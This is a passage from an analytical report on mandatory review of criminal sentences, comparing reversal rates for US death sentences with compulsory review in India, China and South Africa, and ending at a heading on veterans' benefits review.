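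The seven justices in the majority dismissed the case because Whitmore had no standing, meaning no right to bring it. They did not decide whether the Constitution requires an appeal in every capital case. Fitzsimmons (1992), in *Whitmore v. (Versus) Arkansas*, argued that they were wrong to leave that question open.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, dissented from Rehnquist's opinion and would have held that the Constitution requires an appeal in capital cases whether the defendant wants one or not. He wrote that the Supreme Court had upheld Georgia's death penalty law in 1976 largely because it required review of every death sentence, and that the Court had also counted mandatory review in California's favour in 1984. He added that courts reversed too many death sentences on appeal for the appeal to be dispensable. In a 1979 dissent, in the case of a condemned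 man named Bishop, he had already argued that a prisoner cannot waive a challenge to his execution, because the ban on cruel and unusual punishments also protects society's interest in how the state uses its power.

The objection to forced appeals is that the life at stake belongs to the prisoner. The law lets a competent adult plead guilty and abandon an appeal against a long prison term, so it is odd to forbid the same choice when the sentence is death. Simmons also had a moral reason for his decision, telling a psychiatrist that it would be "a terrible miscarriage of justice" for people to kill and not be executed. A court that forces an appeal on such a man overrides his considered view of what he deserves. California went further and made Stanworth keep a lawyer who worked against his wishes.

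The reply is that an appeal also tests whether the state is acting lawfully, and the prisoner's consent cannot settle that. Justice Byron White argued in 1976, in the case of Gary Gilmore, who had also declined to seek relief, that a defendant's consent does not entitle a state to inflict a punishment that the Constitution forbids. The judges in *Stanworth* drew on an earlier ruling that a defendant cannot waive a legal requirement that jurors stay together while they deliberate, because the rule serves the public as well as him.

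This reply seems strong enough to justify reading the record, which only requires the prisoner to wait, though waiting is a real burden for someone who wants to leave death row. It is a weaker justification for imposing a lawyer. Arkansas's compromise addresses a different question, because finding that a prisoner understands his choice does not establish whether his sentence is lawful. The court itself considered Stanworth competent, but if it had accepted his waiver, California could have executed him on the verdict of a wrongly selected jury. Brennan dissented again later in 1990 when the Court, over the objection of James Edward Smith's mother, let stand a finding that Smith, a Texas prisoner, was competent to give up further appeals.

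The autonomy objection applies only to people who have chosen not to appeal. Unlike Simmons, most people who leave a decision uncontested have not considered an appeal and rejected it, so a review does not go against their wishes.

Under Article 66 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, in the version that took effect in 2019, a military appeal court automatically reviews any court-martial that ends in a death sentence, an officer's dismissal, a dishonourable or bad-conduct discharge, or at least two years' confinement. The accused may waive the review unless the sentence is death. The court used to reweigh the evidence in every case, but Congress limited this for offences committed since the start of 2021. For those offences, the court reweighs the evidence only if the accused asks and points to a specific weakness in the proof. If the accused doesn't ask, the court still reviews the case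 for legal errors.

### How many death sentences the courts reverse

The largest count is in *A broken system* (Gelman, Liebman and colleagues, 2003), which traced all 5,826 death verdicts that 34 states imposed between 1973 and 1995. A verdict could pass through three stages of review. On direct appeal, judges, usually in the state's highest court, examined the trial record. In state post-conviction review, state judges then considered claims based on facts outside that record, such as a defence lawyer's failure to investigate. Finally, in federal habeas corpus, federal judges reconsidered the claims that rested on federal law.

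The reversal rate in these data depends on which verdicts are counted. By 1995, courts had reversed 40 per cent of all the verdicts, but more than half were still under review. Of the verdicts whose review had finished, 87 per cent had been reversed. That figure is much too high as a forecast, because one reversal at any stage ends the process, while a verdict that survives has to pass all three stages, which took 10 to 12 years on average. Verdicts that finished early were therefore mostly reversals. At the first stage alone, judges reversed 41 per cent of the verdicts they had finally ruled on.

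Gelman and colleagues' own estimate of the total works through the stages in order. State post-conviction courts reversed 10 per cent of the verdicts that survived the first stage, and federal courts reversed 40 per cent of the verdicts that reached a final decision there. Of every 100 verdicts, 41 fall at the first stage and 59 go on. About 6 of those fall at the second stage, and 40 per cent of the remaining 53, or about 21, at the third:

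0.41 + (0.59 × 0.10) + (0.53 × 0.40) = 0.68

This is the source of the claim that courts overturn two-thirds of American death sentences. The 10 per cent is a minimum, because it counts verdicts still waiting at the second stage as having survived. But the estimate also assumes that federal courts would treat the remaining verdicts like those they had already decided. That may be too pessimistic, because a disproportionate share of the decided verdicts came from the years when the law was least settled.

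Latzer and Cauthen found a much lower reversal rate, 26.3 per cent. They collected all 1,676 capital cases that the highest courts of 14 states decided on direct appeal between 1992 and 2002. The judges affirmed 1,235, overturned the conviction in 180 and overturned only the sentence in 261, almost six in ten of the reversals.

| | Gelman and colleagues | Latzer and Cauthen | Waters and colleagues |
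|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Sentences of 1973–1995 | Appeals decided 1992–2002 | Appeals decided in 2010 |
| States | 34 | 14, without California | All that decided capital appeals |
| Cases | 5,826 verdicts | 1,676 direct appeals | 134 direct appeals |
| Reversed on direct appeal | 41% | 26% | 19% |
| Reversed at any stage | 68% (estimate) | Not counted | Not counted |

The last column comes from *Criminal Appeals in State Courts* (Waters, Gallegos and colleagues, 2015), a national survey for the US Department of Justice. Limiting the comparison to direct appeals removes much of the gap between 68 and 26 per cent, but 41 per cent is still well above 26, and 26 above 19.

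Latzer and Cauthen attribute the difference between their figure and Columbia's mainly to the period studied. The US Supreme Court remade the rules for capital trials in 1976 and kept revising them for about fourteen years. Trial judges who followed the rules of the day could later find that they had changed, as the judge in Stanworth's case did in the 1960s. Latzer and Cauthen also note that 41 per cent is not extraordinary by older standards, since an earlier study found that state supreme courts reversed 35.6 per cent of criminal cases between 1870 and 1970.

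California's absence from the 14 states hardly affects the comparison. Its supreme court decided 271 of the capital appeals in the Columbia data and affirmed 185 of them. Without California's cases, the national reversal rate would still be about 41 per cent. The other differences in coverage are harder to adjust for. Waters and colleagues use a broad definition of reversal, counting any appeal in which the court sent back or modified any part of the trial court's decision, yet their rate is the lowest of the three. It is also based on only about 26 reversals in a single year.

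### Whether the reversals corrected errors

As section 2 showed, a reversal rate is not an error rate, and critics of the Columbia study have long suspected that judges reverse death sentences on technicalities. Gelman and colleagues tested this by reading the reasons for about 830 reversals on direct appeal. Only one rested on evidence that the police had obtained through an improper search, the ground that people most often call a technicality. The most common fault, present in a fifth of the sample, was a finding that the murder had an aggravating feature that made it punishable by death when the evidence or the law did not support that finding. In most cases, judges may reverse only if the error could have changed the outcome, so harmless mistakes in those cases do not count towards the reversal rate.

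The outcomes of the retrials give some support to the same view. The researchers followed up 257 reversals from state post-conviction review and found that only 18 per cent led to a new death sentence. Another 9 per cent ended in acquittal, and the rest ended in lesser outcomes. If the first trials had been sound, one would expect more of the retrials to end the same way.

But a retrial is an imperfect test. Years have passed, witnesses have died or moved away, and prosecutors may accept a prison sentence to avoid a second trial. Latzer and Cauthen note that prosecutors quite often drop such cases, and warn against treating a failed retrial as proof of innocence. Some of the original decisions in the 82 per cent were surely correct, but the state could no longer prove its case or no longer wanted to.

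Reversal rates also vary by state. Gelman and colleagues found that states which imposed more death sentences relative to their number of homicides tended to have a higher share of them reversed. This fits the idea that reversals partly reflect the quality of the original decisions, since a state that seeks death in weaker cases should have more of its sentences reversed. But the study is observational, and these states differ from others in many ways.

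### Capital and other appeals

Other criminal appeals show how much a reversal rate depends on the way cases reach the court. According to Waters and colleagues, the states' highest courts reversed 18.6 per cent of death penalty appeals and 7.7 per cent of other felony appeals in 2010. The second figure is a share of all the other felony appeals, most of which the courts dismissed without considering whether the trial court had been right. The two rates therefore do not show that death sentences contain more than twice as many errors.

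| Appeals decided in 2010 | Examined on the merits | Reversed, of all appeals | Reversed, of those examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty, highest courts | 92% | 18.6% | 20% |
| Other felonies, highest courts | 21% | 7.7% | 37% |
| Other felonies, intermediate courts | 86% | 15.1% | 18% |

The last column, which is calculated from the two before it, shows the opposite comparison. When a highest court agreed to examine an ordinary felony case, it reversed more than a third of the time, because it had mostly chosen cases in which something looked wrong. Across all criminal appeals that needed the highest court's permission, the judges examined only 8 per cent but reversed about 71 per cent of those. The fairest comparison for capital appeals is with appeals in the intermediate courts, which must hear most of the cases that defendants bring. The reversal rates in that comparison are almost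 the same, at 20 and 18 per cent.

That near match is rather surprising. An automatic trigger brings in hopeless cases like McGuire's along with strong ones, whereas one might expect defendants who have to file an appeal to do so only when they have some chance of winning. Perhaps defendants facing long sentences appeal whatever their chances, so the two groups differ less than the rules suggest. Or judges may look harder when a life is at stake and find more to correct. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, but it gives some support to the idea that people who bear the cost of appealing select their stronger cases. State prosecutors, who can choose which cases to appeal, filed 760 of the petitions in the highest courts and won reversals in 40 per cent of them, while defendants filed 17,737 and won reversals in 5 per cent.

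### What the automatic appeal leaves behind

The Columbia data cover three stages of review, so they show roughly what the first reviewer missed, which most review systems cannot do. Gelman and colleagues estimate that 68 of every 100 verdicts would be reversed, 41 of them on direct appeal, or about 60 per cent of the reversals. Judges at later stages would reverse the other 27, which the first court had affirmed.

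Sixty per cent is only a rough detection rate, because nobody knows how many wrong verdicts survived all three stages, and some of the later reversals may themselves have been mistakes or have applied rules that did not exist at the time of the first appeal. The figure is still sobering, given that only a few hundred cases a year receive this review, a state's most senior judges conduct it, and a life is at stake.

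The main reason is that those judges had only the trial record. The researchers found that incompetent defence lawyers accounted for about a third of the 497 reversals at the second and third stages, and misconduct by police or prosecutors, including hidden evidence, for roughly another fifth. A transcript rarely shows the witness a lawyer failed to find or the document a prosecutor withheld, so reading it more carefully would not have uncovered most of these errors.

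Latzer and Cauthen observe that courts usually cannot consider new evidence of innocence until after the direct appeal. For a prisoner with such evidence, a long automatic appeal only delays the stage that could free him. They examined a list of 123 prisoners released from death row since 1973 with evidence of their innocence, and calculated a median of eight years from trial to release. A group opposed to the death penalty compiled the list, and Latzer and Cauthen had not verified the cases.

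Unlike the first review, the later stages, where the hidden errors come to light, are not automatic. The prisoner must file a motion in state court and then a petition in federal court. A prisoner who wants no appeal, or cannot manage one, therefore gets only a careful reading of the record.

### Judges who face voters

The outcome of a death sentence review can depend as much on who conducts it as on what is in the file. In California, the state supreme court under Chief Justice Rose Bird reversed 55 of the 66 death verdicts it reviewed between 1979 and 1986 (83 per cent). Voters then removed her from office, partly because of her record on the death penalty. Under her successor, Malcolm Lucas, the court affirmed 174 of 205 between 1987 and 1995 (85 per cent).

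The same rule sent every death sentence to the same court throughout, so the trigger cannot explain the change. Trials may have improved and the law had certainly become clearer, but it is hard to believe that the share of bad death verdicts fell from 83 to 15 per cent within a few years. The court's reversal rate must have been far from the error rate either before or after the election, and quite possibly both. Gelman and colleagues also describe Bird's defeat as a lesson to elected judges elsewhere about the risks of ruling against the death penalty, and they cite several studies which found that judges in capital cases bend towards their voters' views.

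They also reject the idea that judges opposed to the death penalty explain the national figures. About 90 per cent of the reversals came from state judges, most of whom had to win elections at a time when most voters supported the death penalty. If anything, electoral pressure should have made the reversal rates too low.

Federal judges, who hold office for life, reversed 40 per cent of the verdicts they decided, all of which state courts had already upheld twice. State judges at the previous stage had reversed only 10 per cent. Both stages admit claims from outside the trial record, so the contrast is suggestive, and federal judges' independence from voters is probably part of the explanation. But the percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 10 per cent figure counts unfinished cases as upheld and the 40 per cent figure excludes them.

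### Time and capacity

These courts review very few cases. Latzer and Cauthen's 1,676 appeals average about eleven a year for each of the 14 courts. The median appeal still took 966 days, more than two and a half years, from the death sentence to the decision. In the 2010 survey, the median capital appeal took 888 days, about three times the median for other criminal appeals, and one in twenty took more than 13.9 years.

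The nature of the work can't explain all of the delay, because the courts differ too much. Virginia's supreme court decided the median case 295 days after the sentence, while Ohio, Tennessee and Kentucky each needed more than 1,300 days from the notice of appeal. Judges did not cause all of the delay. Defence lawyers in Georgia took more than eleven times as long as the overall median to file the notice of appeal, because the deadline stopped running while they asked for a new trial. In Kentucky, Washington and Tennessee, the slowest part was preparing the record and the briefs. The highest criminal court in Texas was the slowest to decide once the lawyers had finished.

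Latzer and Cauthen then estimated how much each feature of a case or court affected the total time, holding the others constant. Sending a case through an intermediate court first lengthened the process by about 43 per cent, and Ohio cut its time by a quarter when it dropped that step. A law or court rule designed to speed up capital appeals shortened them by about 14 per cent. Cases that ended in a reversal took about 7 per cent longer, and each extra page of the court's opinion was associated with a further 1.3 per cent increase.

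They recommend abolishing intermediate review and setting deadlines, which is reasonable if the delay comes from cases waiting. But their data end with the direct appeal, so the data cannot show whether Virginia's judges missed more errors than Ohio's. If deadlines also reduce the time judges spend reading, judges may miss more errors, as the hurried reviewers in section 2 did.

California had one of the five largest backlogs of capital verdicts awaiting appeal, according to later work by the Columbia group that Latzer and Cauthen cite. Its supreme court's output has been fairly steady. The court reviewed 205 verdicts between 1987 and 1995, about 23 a year, and Waters and colleagues counted 20 in 2010, more than in any other state except Florida. A court that decides about twenty of these cases a year cannot do much to reduce a queue of several hundred, however strict its duty to examine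 each record.

The state does not execute a prisoner until the court rules, so the delay mainly burdens victims' families and prisoners whose sentences the court eventually reverses, who spend those years on death row.

American courts decided 134 capital appeals in 2010, out of about 69,000 criminal appeals, or roughly one in 500. Death sentences are rare enough that a state can promise that its most senior judges will read every record, but even so these reviews take years. An agency that used stakes to select automated decisions for review would need a category nearly as narrow, or a much shorter review.

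## Court records: compulsory review of sentences in India, China and South Africa

India and China, like many American states, require a higher court to review death sentences. South Africa requires review in far more ordinary cases, including many prison sentences of only a few months. A judge there reads the record, and the review is much shorter than in death penalty cases. Humans made all the decisions in this section, both at trial and on review.

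### Confirmation in India

When a sessions court in India, which tries serious crimes, sentences someone to death, the state cannot carry out the sentence until a High Court confirms it. Bar and Bench's *High Courts have confirmed only 10% of death sentences since 2016* explains that the High Court must examine every such case to guard against serious miscarriages of justice. Section 366 of the old Code of Criminal Procedure imposed this duty, and section 407 of its replacement now does. The High Court can confirm the sentence, commute it to imprisonment, acquit the prisoner or send the case back. If it confirms the sentence, the prisoner can still appeal to the Supreme Court.

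A High Court can also look beyond the trial record, as it did for Sanjay Singh, who killed his mother, his brother and his pregnant sister-in-law in 2014. A sessions court sentenced him to death in 2021. According to ETV Bharat's *Uttarakhand HC Quashes Death Sentence In Triple Murder Case* (2026), the High Court appointed a senior lawyer to represent him, and the lawyer reported that he was mentally ill. A medical board agreed. The High Court sent the case back to the trial court, which found no evidence that he had been ill at the time of the killings and kept its sentence. In October 2026 the High Court quashed the sentence and ordered the state to treat him and release him once he recovered. American judges on direct appeal have only the trial record, so they could hardly have learned what the medical board found.

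### What the High Courts decided

The best figures come from the Square Circle Clinic, formerly Project 39A, a research group at NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad. It compiles an annual report from court websites, judgments and other records. The February 2026 edition covers 2016 to 2025.

| | High Courts, all sentences decided | High Courts, sentences also imposed in the decade | Supreme Court |
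|---|---|---|---|
| Death sentences decided | 1,085 | 842 | 153 |
| Confirmed | 106 (9.8%) | 70 (8.3%) | 19 (12.4%) |
| Commuted | 515 (47.5%) | 411 (48.8%) | 71 (46.4%) |
| Ended in acquittal | 376 (34.7%) | 258 or 285 | 38 (24.8%) |
| Other outcomes | 88 (8.1%) | 103 or 76 | 25 (16.3%) |

The other outcomes, calculated here as the remainder, include retrials and cases that ended because the prisoner died.

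Press reports give two figures for the acquittals, and both appear to be right. Bar and Bench gives 376, while The Wire, quoting the report, gives 326 persons in 191 cases. The 376 are sentences, since the report's acquittal rate of 34.65 per cent is 376 out of 1,085 sentences. The report also says that higher courts acquitted 364 people from death row over the decade, which is 326 plus the 38 whom the Supreme Court acquitted, so the 326 are people. The figures differ because one person can receive several death sentences. Surendra Koli, convicted over a series of killings in Nithari, near Delhi, had received 12 death sentences and won 13 acquittals by the time of his death (Hindustan Times, *12 death sentences, 13 acquittals later, Nithari’s Surendra Koli found dead*, 2026).

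The middle column covers only sentences that trial courts imposed from 2016 onwards. For these, Deccan Herald's *High courts upheld only 8% of death sentences* reports 258 acquittals, while Supreme Court Observer's *What Supreme Court acquittals reveal about the death penalty in India* reports 285. The difference changes the acquittal rate by only about three percentage points. Subtracting the middle column from the first gives 243 older sentences, of which High Courts confirmed 36, or 15 per cent. High Courts have therefore confirmed a smaller share of sentences from the past decade than of older ones.

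Bar and Bench describes a steady decline in confirmations, from 14.2 per cent in 2016 to 7.6 per cent in 2025, but the years in between were uneven. Project 39A's *Annual Statistics 2022* reports that High Courts confirmed the sentences of only 3 of 101 prisoners that year. For 2024, Project 39A's *Annual Statistics* gives 9 of 138. In 2025, the courts confirmed 10 of 131. With numbers this small, a few cases can move the rate by several points. The rate has clearly been low for years, but it is less clear that it is still falling.

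The clinic's data also have gaps. ThePrint's *Trial courts handed 128 death sentences in 2025* (2026) notes that courts do not always publish their judgments, especially in cases of sexual offences against children, and that researchers sometimes had to wait for the High Court's decision to learn the details. These gaps probably affect the clinic's account of the trials more than its count of confirmations.

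### What a persistently high reversal rate can mean

If High Courts reject nine death sentences in ten, trial courts may be making a great many mistakes. The clinic takes this view and, in the report, calls wrongful convictions "a persistent and serious systemic concern". Alternatively, trial and appeal judges may apply different standards to the same facts, or the appeal judges may be too lenient.

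Justice Dipankar Datta of the Supreme Court favours the last of these. In October 2026 his court was hearing a request for early release from a couple serving life sentences for murdering eight people. According to Hindustan Times' *Forgiving nature of Supreme Court has to end* (2026), he blamed high crime on the commuting of death sentences.

Commutations should be considered separately from acquittals. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Bachan Singh* (1980) allows judges to impose death only in the "rarest of rare" cases, when life imprisonment is clearly inadequate. Two careful judges could disagree about whether a murder meets that test, so a commutation may reflect different standards rather than a mistake. Datta's complaint could also apply to commutations, although the courts that grant them are not always lenient. Supreme Court Observer reports that 303 of the 515 High Court commutations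 led to a prison term without the usual chance of early release, in some cases for the rest of the prisoner's life.

An acquittal is much harder to attribute to leniency about punishment, because the court has found guilt unproven. The judgments in the report describe fabricated evidence, witness tampering, coerced confessions and DNA that did not match. Some of those acquitted may still have committed the crime, and a badly run investigation can ruin a sound case. But even if every commutation reflected only the judges' views on punishment, more than a third of the sentences ended with no conviction. This is strong evidence of serious failures in the police investigation or at trial, before the cases reached the High Court.

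The Supreme Court's decisions suggest that High Courts miss faults in the sentences they confirm. It has ruled on 38 of the 70 recent sentences that High Courts confirmed, and upheld none of the 38. It has also reconsidered its own earlier confirmations in 21 cases and set the sentence aside in 15. Some of these later reversals came from new sentencing rules, so not all of them mean that the first reviewer had overlooked a fault.

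Even if the Supreme Court eventually rejects all 70, the High Courts will have made about nine in ten of the reversals in that group. The equivalent share for the first stage of American review was about 60 per cent. The Indian courts' higher share is probably due in part to their access to new evidence. It is also higher because a court that rejects almost every sentence leaves few for later courts to reject. The figures also cannot show how many of the High Courts' reversals were mistaken, because an acquittal usually ends the case.

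Only a death sentence triggers confirmation, so someone whom a sessions court sends to prison for life gets no automatic review, even if the trial was just as bad. Supreme Court Observer suspects that procedural failures are worse in life-sentence cases, since nobody has to examine them. Bhatnagar (2026), in *Death Penalty in India and The Perils of Sentencing Exceptionalism*, attributes the special treatment of death sentences to the view that an irreversible punishment calls for the highest degree of protection. That is a sound reason to review death sentences, but High Courts find wrongful convictions in a third of them, and it would be surprising if none occurred in murder cases that ended in a life sentence.

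### Why trial courts keep imposing death sentences

Despite years of these results, trial judges still sentenced 128 people to death in 2025, and the yearly total has stayed between 76 and 166 throughout the decade.

Haste is part of the explanation. The Supreme Court had recognised that trial courts were passing death sentences without any information about defendants' lives (Oxford Law Blogs, *Death penalty sentencing in India*, 2025). In *Manoj v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (2022), it told them to obtain a psychological evaluation, a probation officer's report and a record of the prisoner's conduct in jail before deciding, all of which take time to prepare. But according to The Indian Express' *In 10 years, trial courts handed death to over 1,300 people*, judges in 18 cases in 2025 passed sentence on the day of the conviction, and in more than two-thirds of cases the sentencing hearing took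 place within five days. The clinic found that 79 of 83 sentencing decisions that year broke the *Manoj* rules.

Trial courts may also lack the means to comply. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ordered them to call for reports on the crime and the offender after every conviction for an offence that carries the death penalty. The National Legal Services Authority, the public legal aid body, objected that many trial courts did not have the resources, and that in many of these cases nobody was considering a death sentence. Hindustan Times' *SC rolls back blanket rule on death-penalty reports* reports that the court agreed and withdrew the order. High Courts must still ask for the reports when a death sentence reaches them for confirmation and the trial court has not obtained them. Fewer cases then need reports, which makes the work more manageable, but the reviewing court has to obtain reports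 that the trial judge should already have had.

Confirmation may itself weaken the trial judge's sense of responsibility, as in the model by Chopard and colleagues in section 2. An Indian trial judge knows that no one will be executed on her decision alone. She can satisfy an angry public with a death sentence and leave the High Court to reduce it. The High Court takes nearly three years on average to decide, and by then she has probably moved on to other cases.

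The figures fit this account but cannot confirm it, because every Indian death sentence goes to a High Court, leaving no unreviewed sentences for comparison. Section 5 describes a random test of whether review improves first decisions. The count of death sentences also omits murderers whom trial judges could have sentenced to death but sent to prison instead. If that group has grown, judges may have become more restrained than the steady totals suggest.

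Politicians, meanwhile, have tried to extend the death penalty to new offences. Bakshi (2026), in *Acquittal Rate Of HCs In Death Penalty Case Four Times Confirmation Rate*, counts at least 17 bills in ten years that would have done so. Trial judges therefore get conflicting signals from legislators and higher courts, and those from the higher courts usually reach them late.

### Waiting on death row

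At the end of 2025, 574 people were on death row in India, up from 400 in 2016. The High Courts had not yet decided the cases of 478 people, who had been waiting an average of 2.99 years, according to the Indian news site Scroll. In Jammu and Kashmir the average was 11.53 years.

The High Courts decided the cases of 131 people in 2025, slightly more than the 128 whom trial courts sentenced to death. At that pace, they would need more than three and a half years to decide the cases of the 478 people already waiting. If they rule as they did in 2025, well over 400 of those waiting, a majority of everyone on death row, will lose their death sentences.

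The time taken varies widely around the average. Bakshi reports that the fastest High Court decision of the decade took 28 days and the slowest 14.62 years. Cases that reach the Supreme Court take longer still. Of the 38 people that court acquitted, 27 had spent between five and ten years on death row, and the longest wait was more than 20 years. Fehmida Sayyed was sentenced to death in 2009 for her part in the Mumbai bombings of 2003, and her sentence was confirmed in 2012. Her appeal to the Supreme Court was still pending in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *From terror blasts to child murders and honour killings* (2026).

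Delay also reduces the value of a successful review. In October 2026 the Supreme Court commuted the death sentence of a man who had murdered his six-year-old stepdaughter in 2018. The trial court had sentenced him on the day it convicted him. Hindustan Times' *Capital punishment only possible if reformation of convict is ruled out* reports that he had spent about seven years under sentence of death. He will now be imprisoned for life instead of executed, but the commutation cannot undo those years. The people whom the courts acquitted lost more, and in September 2025 three of them asked the Supreme Court to order the state to compensate them.

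### Review by China's highest court

In 2007 China's Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, regained final authority to review death sentences. A capital case starts in an Intermediate People's Court and then goes to the High People's Court of the province. If both courts approve immediate execution, the sentence still needs the Supreme People's Court's approval. Death sentences suspended for two years, which usually become prison terms, need only the High People's Court's approval.

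Dui Hua, an American organisation that works for prisoners in China, reports that judges travel from Beijing to interview the defendant as well as reading the file. Since 2012 the law has also required the court to hear the defence lawyer, but only if the lawyer asks. A prisoner without an active lawyer may therefore have nobody to argue his case at the last stage, much like McGuire in California in 1937. Interviews in distant provinces also take up judges' time, and one estimate before the change was that at least 300 new judges would need training.

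Li Budu, from Sichuan, was sentenced to death in 2007 for transporting more than 1,000 grams of heroin, at least 20 times the amount that made the crime capital. He lost his appeal. The Supreme People's Court accepted that he deserved severe punishment but overturned the death sentence because of his family's poverty and other mitigating facts. The judges observed that people who transport drugs rather than make or sell them are usually farmers, the unemployed or people from poor border regions. Like many Indian commutations, the reversal corrected the punishment and left the conviction in place, since Li's guilt was never in doubt.

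### What a falling reversal rate can mean

According to official statements, the court rejected about 15 per cent of death sentences in 2007 and 7 per cent in 2011. In 2014, according to Dui Hua, court officials estimated the share at nearly 10 per cent. Dui Hua then obtained 525 of the court's reviews from 2013 to 2015 and found that only 2 per cent were reversals.

These numbers come from two different sources, so they can't be read as a single decline from 15 to 2 per cent. The official figures fell and then rose a little. The 2 per cent figure comes from a collection of documents that covers the same years as the official estimate of 10 per cent, so at least one of the two must be a poor guide to what the court was doing.

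Chance cannot explain the gap. If the court had rejected 10 per cent of all sentences, a random sample of 525 reviews would have contained about 52 reversals, give or take 14. The actual sample had about 10. A random sample with so few reversals would imply a true rate between roughly 1 and 3.5 per cent.

But nothing suggests that the sample was random. Dui Hua estimates that China executed about 2,400 people a year in this period, which implies more than 7,000 reviews over three years, so the 525 were perhaps 7 per cent of the total. Both reversal rates could be correct if a reversal was less than a fifth as likely as an approval to end up in the sample. That imbalance is large but not implausible. Courts might well release approvals more freely, because an approval closes the case, whereas a reversal often sends it back to a lower court, where it is still open and may be embarrassing. Officials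 also had a reason to round their estimate upwards, because a higher reversal rate makes the review look more rigorous.

If the official fall in the reversal rate from 15 to 7 per cent was real, the most favourable explanation is that lower courts learned which death sentences Beijing would reject and stopped passing them. After enough decisions like Li's, a provincial judge might sentence a poor drug courier to prison instead of death. Dui Hua's estimates of executions fit this explanation, since they drop from 6,500 in 2007 to about 2,400 in 2013. In that case the review would be doing most of its good by deterring death sentences, and a falling reversal rate would be a sign of success.

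The same fall could also mean that the reviewers had become less demanding. They may have been strict in the first year, when the reform was new and closely watched, and then grown used to approving what the provinces sent them. Overwork seems less likely, because if executions fell by almost two-thirds, so did the number of sentences to review, and the judges should have had more time for each.

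Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how sound the sentences were before review. An outside panel could reread a random sample of files from 2007 and 2011 without knowing what the court had decided. Fewer faults in the later files would mean that the lower courts had improved, while just as many would mean that the reviewers were missing more.

Nobody outside the Chinese state can run such a test, because the figures on the death penalty are secret. Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025 Report* says China has yet to publish any, and that available information points to thousands of executions and death sentences each year. Amnesty stopped publishing its own estimates in 2009 because the authorities were misrepresenting them. Without a count of death sentences, no one can check an official percentage, count the people the reversals saved or judge whether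 525 documents resemble the rest. No one can know how many innocent people the court has approved for execution, either. Dui Hua's totals are also estimates, so the argument that lower courts improved rests on numbers that may be badly wrong.

Indian High Courts overturn most death sentences, and trial courts carry on much as before. China's court overturns few, possibly because lower courts have adjusted. The reversal rates alone therefore do not show that Indian trial courts are far worse than Chinese ones, or that Indian reviewers are far better.

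### South Africa's review of short sentences

South Africa's magistrates' courts deal with most ordinary crime. Under section 302 of the *Criminal Procedure Act, 1977*, a High Court judge must review a prison sentence of more than three months if the magistrate has held the rank for less than seven years. For magistrates with seven years or more, the threshold is six months. Larger fines can also lead to review. Defendants who had a lawyer at trial are exempt.

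Review thus depends on both the stakes and two signs that something may have gone wrong. An inexperienced magistrate is more likely to make a mistake, and a defendant without a lawyer is less likely to notice it or to appeal. This is the clearest attempt in any of these court systems to send reviewers to the cases that complaints would miss. Its weakness is that it assumes anyone with a lawyer has been properly defended. In the American data in section 3, incompetent defence lawyers accounted for about a third of the reversals at the later stages.

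The review takes place on paper. Section 303, as the Free State High Court quotes it, gives the clerk of the magistrate's court one week to send the record to the High Court. The magistrate may add remarks, and the convicted person has three days after the sentence to submit a written statement. The registrar then gives the file to a judge, who reviews it in chambers without a hearing. Three days is very little time for someone who has just gone to prison and has no lawyer, but the review goes ahead even if he writes nothing.

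A judge who sees a problem usually sends questions to the magistrate before deciding. Skelton (2013), a professor of law at the University of Pretoria, writes that the procedure is closer to an appeal than an ordinary review because the judge has wider powers. The judge can deal with the conviction as well as the sentence, and can consider more than whether the magistrate followed the right steps.

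The published judgments show errors that no one else seems likely to have caught. In one, Judge Mantame found that a magistrate had failed to explain the law to a man who had no lawyer and "knew nothing about the rule of law". She set aside his conviction and sentence and ordered his fine refunded. She refused to send the case back for a new trial, because he should not suffer twice for the magistrate's mistake.

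Another magistrate convicted a man called Mkhonza of dealing in dagga (cannabis), relying on a legal presumption that anyone found with more than 115 grams was a dealer. The Constitutional Court had struck down that presumption almost three decades earlier, according to the judgment published by GroundUp. Even the prosecution asked the High Court to set the conviction aside. A defendant without a lawyer could hardly have known that the rule was void, and the magistrate evidently did not know either. If the magistrate had applied it to other people, those who had lawyers or whose sentences fell below the threshold would not have received automatic review.

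Reviews can also teach magistrates something. In a Free State judgment available from LawLibrary, a magistrate had himself referred a case to the High Court over the theft of goods worth less than 200 rand. In his explanation to the High Court, he promised to follow a different part of the Act in future to avoid repeating the mistake. The judge remarked that several of the problems became visible only on a particularly thorough reading.

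Readers cannot tell from these judgments how often reviewers find errors. A judge who is satisfied that the proceedings were in accordance with justice certifies the record, usually without publishing a judgment, so the law reports contain mainly the cases that failed review. They also don't include the number of records that reach the High Courts each year. Sher (2017), an acting judge in Cape Town, dealt with seven automatic reviews from four rural courts in a single judgment, which at least suggests that there are many such cases. Calculating a reversal rate would require each High Court to count the records its judges certify as well as those they set aside.

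### Reviews that arrive after the sentence

In India and China, a death sentence is not carried out until it has been reviewed, but a prison sentence in South Africa usually starts at once. A short sentence can therefore end before the review does. Section 303 gives the clerk one week and requires the registrar to act "as soon as possible", but it sets no time limit for the judge's decision.

Mkhonza's case shows how easily review can be delayed. The judge sent the record back to the magistrate with a query, which the magistrate said he received more than four months later. That is longer than some of the sentences that qualify for review. The Citizen's *Man’s dagga sentence revoked after magistrate used law declared unconstitutional* reports that the judge acknowledged Mkhonza might already have served his sentence if he had been unable to pay the fine. The judge gave judgment without first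 looking for the cause of the delay, because doing so would have held up the case further. He ordered an investigation and a report within 30 days on how to prevent such delays.

In Namibia, which has a similar automatic review, the delay certainly deprived one prisoner of his remedy. Machenje Joseph went to prison in July 2020 after a trial that the High Court later found full of serious irregularities. According to Namibian Sun's *Lower court criticised for shoddy work*, the magistrate took months to answer the High Court's questions. By the time Judge Salionga set the proceedings aside, Joseph had served his whole term.

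Suspending every sentence until the review is finished would prevent this, but it would also free people the magistrate had rightly imprisoned, and some of them would not come back. A less drastic remedy would be to review the shortest sentences first and to release a prisoner on bail whenever a judge's query goes unanswered for more than a few weeks. Delays would then shorten some valid sentences rather than keep people in prison who should not be there.

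## Agency records: benefits decisions reviewed at random or by category

The courts in sections 3 and 4 reviewed every case that met the rule, which left no similar unreviewed cases for comparison. For more than a decade, the American agency that hears appeals over veterans' benefits instead reviewed a random share of its draft decisions and issued the rest without review, so researchers could measure what the review achieved. Human officials made all the decisions discussed in this section.

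### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

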